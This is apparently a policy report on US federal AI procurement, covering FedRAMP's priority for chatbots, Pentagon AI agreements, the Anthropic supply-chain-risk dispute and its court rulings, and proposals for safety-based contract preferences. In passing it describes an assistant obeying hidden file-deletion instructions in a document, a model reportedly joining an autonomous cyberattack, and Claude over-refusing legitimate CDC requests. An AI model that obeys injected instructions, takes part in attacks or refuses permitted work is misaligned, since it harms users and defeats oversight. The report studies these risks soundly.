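Some AI developers entered the federal market much faster than most cloud companies had, partly because officials gave them priority. By the fall of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity had FedRAMP certifications, and the Pentagon had agreements to run several companies' models on classified networks. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, but it lost its defense business after refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

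### Why FedRAMP put chatbots first

The General Services Administration (GSA) had an earlier plan to favor AI. GSA (2024) expected to let up to twelve AI services start the normal authorization process early, using a formula that focused on providers with current demand.

On August 12, 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, made up of agencies' technology chiefs, urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritize AI chatbots that federal employees would use routinely. FedRAMP began doing so on August 18. Under the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published, a service had to meet five conditions:

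- It had business features such as single sign-on, automatic management of user accounts and usage analytics.
- It kept customers' data separate, and nothing the model learned from that data could leave the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the 24 largest agencies wanted it, or the Council specifically recommended it.
- Agencies could buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts with terms agreed in advance.
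- Its provider could meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

FedRAMP gave accepted providers extra help and let them submit to the first 20x pilot at any time. They could also enter the second pilot, which was closed to most other firms.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on FedRAMP's priority list. Google's Gemini for Government also held a pilot certification by November 2026, Will reported, but at Class B rather than ChatGPT's Class C. Perplexity's full Class C certification allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use its AI search service. Perplexity earned it after FedRAMP opened the 20x path to everyone, so it is harder to tell how much the priority for AI helped.

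### The advantage for established products

The criteria favored firms that already had a finished product and interested agencies. To reach the five-agency threshold, an AI service that FedRAMP had not yet approved had to attract about as much interest as the average approved service had in 2023. Expressing interest is easier than adopting a product, but a firm still needs staff to approach five agencies. The alternative, a recommendation from the Council, required technology chiefs to know the product already.

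The other conditions further limited who could qualify. A startup would struggle to meet the two-month deadline if it still had to build its security features. A developer whose model analyzed satellite images could not qualify, however many agencies wanted the model, because the priority covered only conversational AI.

Officials had a reasonable case for focusing on popular products. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said the Council was "prioritizing tech that agencies need and want most", according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). FedRAMP has few reviewers, and an approval helps the government more when many agencies use it. The administration also wanted to carry out its AI Action Plan, which called for agencies to adopt AI quickly.

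But the focus on AI also put a burden on other firms. GSA (2025) acknowledged that it would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects. OpenAI and Google's advantage shrank in August 2026, when most providers became able to apply without a sponsor, but by then both companies had had time to win users inside agencies.

### The defense agreements of July 2025

In July 2025, the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security work. Each received an agreement worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

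The agreements offered the four companies more than money. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, data for testing their models, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In turn, they would advise the department on its AI strategy. Unlike developers outside the program, who have to guess what the military will want next, these four could learn it from officials and help shape it.

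### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI. Google's Gemini was the first model available. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three had cleared IL5, the level for the department's more sensitive unclassified data. The department had planned to add Anthropic's Claude until it had a dispute with the company.

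Access to classified networks widened in 2026. OpenAI reportedly reached an agreement on February 27. DW reported that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

The developers reached agencies by different routes, and some details are not public.

| Developer | Civilian approval | Defense access | Whose approvals it used |
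|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Pilot Class B for Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil and a classified agreement | Probably its own, since it also runs a large government cloud |
| OpenAI | Pilot Class C for ChatGPT | GenAI.mil and a classified agreement | Its own for civilian agencies; unclear for defense |
| Anthropic | FedRAMP High authorization for Claude in 2025; 20x process under way | Classified work until the removal in 2026 | Its own facility clearance, with partners' platforms running the models |
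| SpaceX | Unclear | GenAI.mil and a classified agreement | Unclear |
| Perplexity | Full Class C | Not among the seven companies in May 2026 | Its own |
| Reflection | Unclear | A classified agreement | Unclear |

Anthropic's case is the best documented because of its lawsuits. DCSA vetted the company for 18 months before granting the clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic supplied its models to the department or a prime contractor but did not run them for the military, and the department used them on partners' platforms. Even a developer with its own clearance may therefore depend on a cloud provider.

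Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI, is the closest example of a smaller developer that gained classified access. It is unclear who sponsored Reflection or whether it needed a facility clearance. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a Pentagon official, some of the seven companies had active contracts while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow. Reflection may have had only an agreement.

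An open model could make entry easier. If a cleared contractor can download and run the model, the developer needs no classified data center and few cleared engineers. But a startup that can train a powerful AI model has far more money than most small software firms, so Reflection's agreement is weak evidence that the classified market has opened to those smaller firms.

### The dispute over two uses of Claude

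In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human direction, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

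Pentagon officials thought elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should make such decisions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower and excluded the company only from certain defense procurements.

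Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the department's technology, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could alter or disable its model during a military operation. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

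Anthropic replied that it could not see, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the two limits existed only in its contracts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to the use its executive had questioned. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

### Two courts, two answers

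Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The courts reached opposite results within a month. The table compares the August ruling with the September ruling, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes.

| Question | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
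| Which law applied? | A defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its use, whatever the motive |
| Can Anthropic control Claude? | Not after delivery | Yes, by training each new version |
| Did the government punish protected speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
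| Was the lack of advance notice unlawful? | Yes | No, Anthropic could respond afterward |
| What happened to the designation? | The court set it aside | The court upheld it |

The rulings conflict partly because they involve different laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions about the narrower law. The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, although the California case also covered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

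The disagreement over control depends on which version of Claude is meant. The military can test a delivered model and keep using it unchanged, but it will want newer versions as the technology improves. The appeals court reasoned that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Needing new versions weakens the buyer's position, but this is true with every developer that trains its own models.

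Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deceptive and subversive acts, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement could also have to choose between accepting the government's terms and being labeled a security threat. The California judge noted that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. The appeals court's majority accepted that Hegseth could go further and cut ties entirely, because checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and costly.

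The government was expected to appeal the August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

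A smaller developer with one large defense contract could have run out of money before the September ruling. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, the appeals court still refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, describing the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

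### Replacing Claude in classified systems

In early March, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, the military's AI-enabled targeting and intelligence system, had switched months earlier.

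The speed of the switch is surprising, given that FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High partly because agencies already depended on it. But the Pentagon had several comparable models to choose from, had already begun working with Anthropic's competitors, and had a secretary determined to switch. Michael said that Maven users preferred ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but he had an interest in presenting the move as a success. The public record doesn't show what the change cost.

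Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake. Using several suppliers makes it easier for the department to drop one, which gives it more power over all of them. This protects the military if a developer falls behind or withdraws. It also makes it harder for a developer to insist on safety limits, because the department can turn to a competitor that doesn't.

### What the approvals leave untested

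FedRAMP approved Claude and DCSA approved Anthropic while the company's two limits were in force. FedRAMP reviewed whether the service protects data, and DCSA reviewed whether the company's owners and managers can be trusted with classified information. Neither assessed whether Claude could safely control a weapon, or whether the military should be allowed to use it that way.

The gap also affects ordinary office work. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarize a document that contains hidden instructions to delete files, and the assistant follows them. FedRAMP's controls can limit the damage by restricting which files the assistant can reach and recording what it did. But a provider can have those controls in place without knowing how often its model follows such instructions.

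The draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*, FedRAMP's earlier AI plan, said that approval does not certify the nature or quality of what a service does. The draft allowed for asking providers about performance and responsible use, but none of the five criteria in 2025 covered either.

Two examples show how little a model's behavior can affect its access. The Pentagon gave xAI its agreement in July 2025, shortly after Grok had produced racist and antisemitic comments. In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already authorized. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of those models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack weeks earlier. Officials may have weighed these incidents privately, but neither incident prevented the developer from gaining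 access.

Some judges have treated unpredictable behavior as a security problem. At the oral argument in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If being a black box were enough to exclude a supplier, the government would have to exclude every developer of advanced AI. To identify the safer models, it would need to measure how each one behaves.

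### Model behavior in the defense contracts

The contracts The Intercept obtained address AI risks, but the released text doesn't require models to pass a safety test. All four developers agreed to forecast dangers that their future models might create and to join the Pentagon in simulated crises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. The forecasts could still be useful, since developers know their unreleased models best, but a forecast doesn't show that a model is safe.

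The government fully redacted the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks. OpenAI says its contract prohibits using its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. In May, a person familiar with another company's agreement told The Commercial Dispatch that the agreement called for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. These terms govern how people use a model but don't set a standard for how reliably it behaves.

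The clearest term about a model's behavior was a requirement for "minimal refusal rates", which appeared in a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI said that it had rejected this language and that the final contract did not include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whether or not the signed contract included the term, the Pentagon appears to have asked for it.

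A buyer can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a contract that measures only refusals could reward a less safe model, because a model that rarely refuses legitimate requests may also rarely refuse harmful ones.

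The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested the behavior of each new Claude model before approving it for operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they gave the model prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and with earlier baselines. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests. These tests come closer to a safety review than anything in FedRAMP or the clearance process, but the public record doesn't show what a model had to do to pass or whether any model failed.

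## Writing a procurement preference for AI developers that meet safety or security conditions

Federal agencies already attach many conditions to the AI they buy, but the main government-wide rules include no preference for developers with safer models or better security. Officials writing one would have to decide what to reward, what evidence to accept and who should pay to produce it. Each choice could shut out small developers, as FedRAMP and facility clearances can.

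### What agencies already require

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies to test vendors' AI products, as far as practicable, before choosing one. When agencies run their own evaluations, they must use data that the vendor can't see. OMB encourages agencies to look for companies that have never considered government work and lets agencies offer incentives for good performance. It also wants agencies to buy as much American-made AI as the law allows, a preference based on a product's origin rather than its safety. These rules don't cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

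In December 2025, OMB added conditions for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to write contracts that require these models to be truthful and politically neutral. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, instructions for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a document such as a model card, which often describes a model's training, risks and test scores. A footnote lets agencies use this material to compare bids if they announce the criteria in advance, so an agency could probably give extra points for strong evidence of safety. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

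Agencies have begun to put these principles into contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that the Department of Energy made compliance a condition of winning a contract and getting paid. The Pentagon issued contract templates on October 20, 2026, and told its offices to adapt them to the risk of each purchase (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

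GSA's own AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The clause lets the government test a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and suspend use of the model at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking. The published descriptions of the clause mention no minimum safety score and no reward for developers that outperform their rivals.

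In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress told the Defense Department to write contractor security requirements to protect its AI systems from theft and tampering, starting with the most capable systems. The department must match the requirements to the risk and consider how much they would slow AI development. It must also build on existing programs where feasible, including CMMC, but it has since suspended CMMC's outside assessments. Contractors may therefore face new AI requirements before the department has decided how to verify compliance with its existing security requirements.

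By June 2027, the department must also finish a framework for assessing AI models, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). An analysis in Lawfare cautions that the framework may focus less on safety than the law's wording suggests.

### Proposals to tie contracts to safety

In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring AI developers to pass a safety review before they can win federal contracts, according to The Star's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). The government would test upcoming models from larger developers for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models under voluntary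 agreements, would lead the testing.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a reporting duty instead, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Their bill would cover companies with Defense Department AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would disclose who has access to their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours and worrying behavior by a model within seven days, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

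In March 2026, California's governor gave state departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which the state's AI vendors would explain their policies, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026).

### What to reward

An agency should score a developer's security and its model's behavior separately, since FedRAMP and facility clearances cover little of the second.

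The agency should reward results it can measure. FedRAMP's deadline of two to four days for dealing with serious flaws is a useful model, because a firm that misses it is less secure. A requirement for a 200-page safety policy would mainly favor firms with more staff to write one.

A single measure can also reward developers for the wrong behavior. If the agency counts only refusals of harmful requests, a developer can score well by making its model refuse almost everything. If it counts only refusals of legitimate requests, as the Pentagon apparently wanted from OpenAI, a developer can score well by removing safeguards. The agency needs to test both and set a minimum score for each.

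The right tests depend on how an agency will use the model. OMB notes that truthfulness will probably matter more than political neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. For that tool, an agency might also test whether attackers can make the model omit an incident.

### A bar to bidding, a scored advantage or a duty after award

Tillipman distinguishes a "floor", which a vendor must meet to be eligible, from a "discriminator", which improves the evaluation of a vendor that meets it. An agency can also impose a condition only on the winning vendor, as the Department of Veterans Affairs does with FedRAMP.

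| Form | What a developer without approval can do | Main danger | Related experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar to bidding | Nothing until it qualifies | Losing bidders pay for approval too | Contracts that require FedRAMP approval at the time of the bid |
| Scored advantage | Win with a better product or a lower price | The advantage becomes a requirement in practice | Prime contractors' preference for subcontractors that are already cleared |
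| Duty after award | Compete, then comply if it wins | The agency depends on the product before the developer complies | FedRAMP's long review of Microsoft's GCC High |

Requiring developers to meet the conditions before award can waste a great deal of money. If ten developers each spend $1.55 million to qualify for one $5 million contract, they spend $15.5 million, more than three times the contract's value. Some could use their approval to bid on other contracts, but others would get no return on the spending. If the requirement applied only after award, only the winner would pay to meet it.

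A scored advantage is gentler, but Tillipman warns that "today's discriminator can become tomorrow's floor". She notes that FedRAMP grew from guidance into law, and she expects similar pressure to build around a voluntary program that President Trump created in June 2026. Under that program, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to an advanced model before other trusted partners get it. An agency could slow the shift from preference to requirement by giving the preference an end date, as OMB did with its December 2025 memo. It could also follow OMB's rule for FedRAMP and make approval a condition of award only if enough vendors have it.

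The three forms suit different risks. A bar makes sense for a severe danger, such as a model that gives attackers substantial help to build a weapon. A scored advantage can reward developers that exceed the minimum. A duty after award suits incident reporting, which can't begin until agencies use the model.

### What evidence should count

Self-reporting is inexpensive but a poor basis for a procurement preference. Hickok (2026) criticizes OMB's December 2025 memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. The inspector general's findings on defense contractors before CMMC show the danger of relying on such evaluations.

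A former reviewer's account of the GCC High assessments suggests that paying an outside assessor doesn't fully solve the problem. An assessor that depends on the developer for its next job has reason not to press too hard. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the assessor itself.

Hidden tests are harder to manipulate, and their cost doesn't depend on the developer's size. Suppose an agency wants to be 95 percent confident that a model follows malicious instructions hidden in documents less than 1 percent of the time. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the model has to pass about 300 in a row. To show a rate below 0.1 percent, it has to pass about 3,000. Even 3,000 automated tests could cost much less than reviewing written policies. But attackers look for the few prompts that work, so the agency also needs skilled testers who try to break the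 model.

The government should publish the standard developers must meet but keep the tests secret. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Tillipman accepts that publishing the test questions would let developers train for them. She objects to keeping the standard secret, because a developer that loses business couldn't effectively challenge the result. She proposes that CAISI publish a common method, that accredited outside assessors run the tests, and that classified threat details go in a separate annex.

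A first-stage review could also accept evidence that developers already have, as FedRAMP does for Class A. Illinois lawmakers passed the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of the most advanced models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). A federal agency could accept such an audit where it covers the same risks as the review, though many small developers won't have one.

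### Who may apply and who pays

Any developer should be able to apply. A sponsorship requirement, or a test of agency interest like the one in FedRAMP's 2025 priority for AI, would favor products that officials already know. Reviewers could handle many applications by running a quick automated test first and fully reviewing only the models that pass.

Many small firms sell products built on another company's model. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March 2026 draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with every part of the clause, even though it could not negotiate the provider's terms. GSA softened this requirement in the final version, under which a prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

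A preference could go further by having each model assessed once and letting every firm that sells it rely on the result. A small seller would then have to prove only that its own changes were safe. OMB already allows agencies to ask a seller about filters, instructions or extra training it has added to another company's model.

If each developer pays for its own assessment, small firms spend the largest share of their sales on it. If the first interested agency pays, every agency has reason to wait for another, as happened with FedRAMP sponsorship. A small charge on all federal AI contracts would avoid both problems, and developers would pay in proportion to what they sold. For example, a charge of 0.5 percent on $5 billion of contracts would raise $25 million, enough for about 68 reviews at $367,000 each, the assessor's fee that one provider reported to GAO.

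### Reuse, renewal, refusal and appeal

One assessment should count at every agency. OMB still requires an authorization to operate for each AI system that an agency operates, and FedRAMP's history shows that separate decisions easily turn into repeated reviews. Agencies could presume that a model's test results are adequate unless they can show that their own use is riskier. They can already share results through USAi, a GSA platform where agencies test and adopt AI. According to Tillipman, CAISI agreed in March 2026 to support evaluations for the platform.

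Renewal should depend on changes to the model as well as on the time since the last review. A developer may replace its model several times in a year, and an old version's results are weak evidence about a new one. The developer could run the automated tests on each version before release and pay for another full review only if the results got much worse or the model gained a dangerous ability. OMB already encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards, and to return to the old one if it doesn't.

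When reviewers refuse approval, they should list every defect at once, to avoid the piecemeal corrections that companies complained about at DCSA. Reviewers also need a deadline that falls before many agencies depend on the product, because refusal becomes hard after that.

A developer should be allowed to retest a model after fixing a defect, but the number of retests on similar tests should be limited, because repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe model will pass by luck. If its chance of doing so is 5 percent per attempt, its chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts is 64 percent.

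Appeals must be fast to help a small firm, which probably couldn't afford litigation as long as Anthropic's. The June 2026 order creates no enforceable rights for developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes prompt judicial review when the government uses emergency powers against an imminent AI threat. If a developer loses the preference, a panel outside the buying agency could decide its appeal within 30 days, and the developer could then go to court.

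### What a 10 percent price preference is worth

Suppose an agency compares bids as if a qualifying developer's price were 10 percent lower. The agency would treat a $5 million bid as $4.5 million, but would still pay $5 million if that bid won. The preference is worth at most $500,000 to the developer, which might otherwise have had to cut its price by that much to win. It is worth less if the nearest rival would have charged more than $4.5 million.

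There appear to be no public cost figures for this kind of AI safety assessment, so this example uses the $1.55 million average from GAO's FedRAMP sample. A developer would need four wins at the full $500,000 to recover that amount. If it wins one bid in four, it would have to bid about 16 times. The cost equals 26 percent of yearly revenue for a $6 million firm and 0.16 percent for a $1 billion firm. If staying qualified costs another $0.5 million a year, as the earlier FedRAMP example assumed, the firm needs one more full-value win every year to cover that.

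Three changes to the design would help in different ways:

- **Staged assessment:** The developer pays $150,000 for a first stage and the other $1.4 million only after it wins a contract.
- **Public funding:** The government pays the assessor's fee for the first review, assumed to be $367,000. The developer still pays for engineering and its own staff.
- **High-risk models only:** A developer pays $20,000 for a test that shows whether its model has dangerous abilities. A low-risk model needs nothing more.

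| Design | Developer's cost | Share of revenue, $6 million firm | Share of revenue, $1 billion firm | Full-value wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment before bidding | $1.55 million | 26% | 0.16% | 4 |
| First stage only | $150,000 | 2.5% | 0.015% | 1 |
| Both stages | $1.55 million | 26% | 0.16% | 4 |
| Publicly funded first review | $1.18 million | 20% | 0.12% | 3 |
| Test for a low-risk model | $20,000 | 0.33% | 0.002% | None, if low-risk contracts carry no preference |

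Staging reduces how much a firm can lose. If a developer has a 50 percent chance of ever winning a contract, its expected cost falls from $1.55 million to $850,000. The first stage provides weaker evidence, so completing it should earn a smaller preference. A 3 percent adjustment would be worth up to $150,000 on the same contract, so one win could cover the cost of the first stage.

Public funding of the review would cover the assessor's fee, which is only part of the cost. But it would also give the government useful data on review prices, which FedRAMP has been unable to collect.

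Limiting the conditions to high-risk models saves a small firm the most money, but only if officials also limit the preference. Otherwise, a developer of low-risk models that skips the assessment may lose contracts to a competitor with a 10 percent advantage. The agency should either drop the preference from low-risk contracts or treat low-risk models as qualified.

A flat percentage preference is also worth more to firms that win large contracts. On a $200 million agreement, 10 percent is worth up to $20 million, about 13 times the cost of qualifying. Capping the advantage at $500,000 per contract would reduce this imbalance, though a firm that wins many contracts would still gain more.

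### Whether easier entry would weaken assurance

Lowering the cost of approval could attract less careful developers even if the passing score stays the same. Suppose 100 developers apply and 10 have unsafe models. If reviewers catch 90 percent of unsafe models and pass all the safe ones, they approve 91 models, one of which is unsafe, or about 1 percent. Now suppose the lower cost brings 1,000 applicants, and 300 have unsafe models. The same reviewers would approve 730 models, and 30 of them, or about 4 percent, would be unsafe.

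The government can spend more on checks as the number of applications grows, and retest approved models at random. It should not bring back sponsors, because a sponsor's interest in a product isn't evidence that it is safe. An expensive process can also fail to provide assurance, as FedRAMP's approval of GCC High showed.

Officials may also be tempted to relax the checks when many firms struggle to pass. The Pentagon probably halted the next phase of CMMC partly because companies had difficulty meeting standards that already applied, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*. Agencies can help small developers by paying for their reviews or giving them more time, without accepting weaker results.

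### Small firms with dangerous models

A small firm can download a powerful model, remove its safeguards and sell the result, so exempting firms with low revenue or few staff could also exempt dangerous models. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would not cover such a firm until its defense deals reached $100 million.

In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends choosing larger developers for review instead of individual models. It argues that today's systems get their abilities from a combination of a base model, the software around it and computing power, so testing the base model alone can miss what the finished system can do. This is a good reason to review a developer's overall security and to test complete systems, but a weaker reason to ignore small developers.

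Safety requirements would be better based on what a system can do than on the size of its developer. Every developer that wants the preference would take the cheap test for dangerous abilities, and a $6 million firm whose system exceeded the test's threshold would face the same safety standard as a $1 billion firm. The government could then pay more of the small firm's costs. Each small firm would be expensive to support, but few are likely to have such systems.

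### Large firms and the standard

Large companies have the lawyers and technical staff to influence the rules. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia all objected to parts of GSA's draft clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). An Nvidia executive wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. That change helps Nvidia, but it also spares small developers whose software never touches such data, so influence by large firms doesn't always hurt small ones. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade group, asked GSA for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens, which would probably help small firms more.

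Developers know their models best, so tests written without them would be worse. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that developers should inform the rules but that the government should set them. Officials could pay small developers and independent researchers for their time on the standard, and try the draft tests with several small firms before adopting them.

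The public should be able to see who asked for each change to a draft. GSA doesn't expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of its drafts, which makes it harder to trace any one company's influence. Americans for Responsible Innovation would also forbid lowering standards once they are set. That would protect the standards from lobbying, but it could lock in a useless paperwork requirement, so the rule should apply only to test results.

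### Officials' power to punish or favor

A safety preference gives officials another way to reward friends and punish critics, a concern the Anthropic dispute has already raised. GSA's clause also leaves officials wide discretion. Its June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor fixed the problem, but the final version allows suspension at any time.

California has responded by using its own purchasing power. The governor's order lets the state's chief information security officer bypass federal supply-chain designations such as the one applied to Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*. This gives a developer another customer, but developers could also face two governments that define safety differently.

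Purchasing terms can work against safety. GSA's March draft would have limited the safeguards that developers could keep in place, according to *Tech Nonprofits to Feds*, a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (McSherry, 2026). Under such terms, a developer could earn a preference for its safeguards and have to switch them off after winning the contract. An agency should decide which safeguards it will accept before it asks for bids.

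The agency can leave officials less discretion to abuse by publishing the passing scores in advance, having graders judge answers without knowing which model produced them, and explaining each refusal in writing. Officials will still have to use some judgment, especially about new dangers that no test covers. They could handle those cases through a separate emergency power that expires unless a court approves it.

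### Whether a preference can change what developers do

$500,000 is very little money for a large developer. If delaying a release by a month to fix a safety problem costs $30 million, the developer would need 60 wins worth the full $500,000 each to make up for it. Some decisions also don't depend on contract revenue. Anthropic, for example, gave up defense business to keep its two limits.

Government purchasing can still affect a much larger market. Tillipman points to Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate versions, and other buyers began asking for the same documentation. A safety assessment that banks and hospitals also trusted could be worth far more to an AI developer than the federal price advantage.

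FedRAMP often led companies to build separate government versions of their products. An AI developer could do the same by selling agencies a more cautious model and giving everyone else the old one. To prevent this, an agency could give the full preference only to developers that use the same core safeguards in their commercial products. Some government uses need different settings, so the agency should let developers explain exceptions.

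A preference is most useful when a developer is close to meeting the standard and needs a modest incentive to finish. It does little to address a danger that a developer could profit from ignoring. For that, the government needs to bar developers that don't meet the standard from bidding, or pass a law that also covers private sales.

### Signs that a preference is rewarding size

Agencies should collect the data from the first day, including data on developers that withdraw or fail.

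| Warning sign | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| Small developers start the process but don't finish | Applications, withdrawals, costs and waiting times at each stage, by firm size |
| Approved models are no safer than others | Hidden tests on random samples of approved and unapproved models |
| The preference mostly helps large firms win large contracts | Who won each contract, and who would have won without the adjustment |
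| Developers improve only their government versions | The same tests on government and commercial versions |
| Officials make exceptions for favored suppliers | A public list of waivers, refusals and appeals, with reasons |
| Paperwork grows while test results stay the same | Staff hours per application, compared with changes in test scores |

The most revealing comparison is between large and small developers whose models are equally safe. If the government runs a free hidden test before applicants pay for anything else, it will have scores even for applicants that later drop out. Suppose 40 large and 40 small developers pass that test, but only 12 of the small ones complete the process, compared with 36 of the large ones. The models' scores can't explain that gap. Officials should ask the 28 small developers that dropped out whether they left because of money, delay, paperwork or a lack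 of interest in government work, and change the process accordingly.

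## Opening classified cooperation to AI developers

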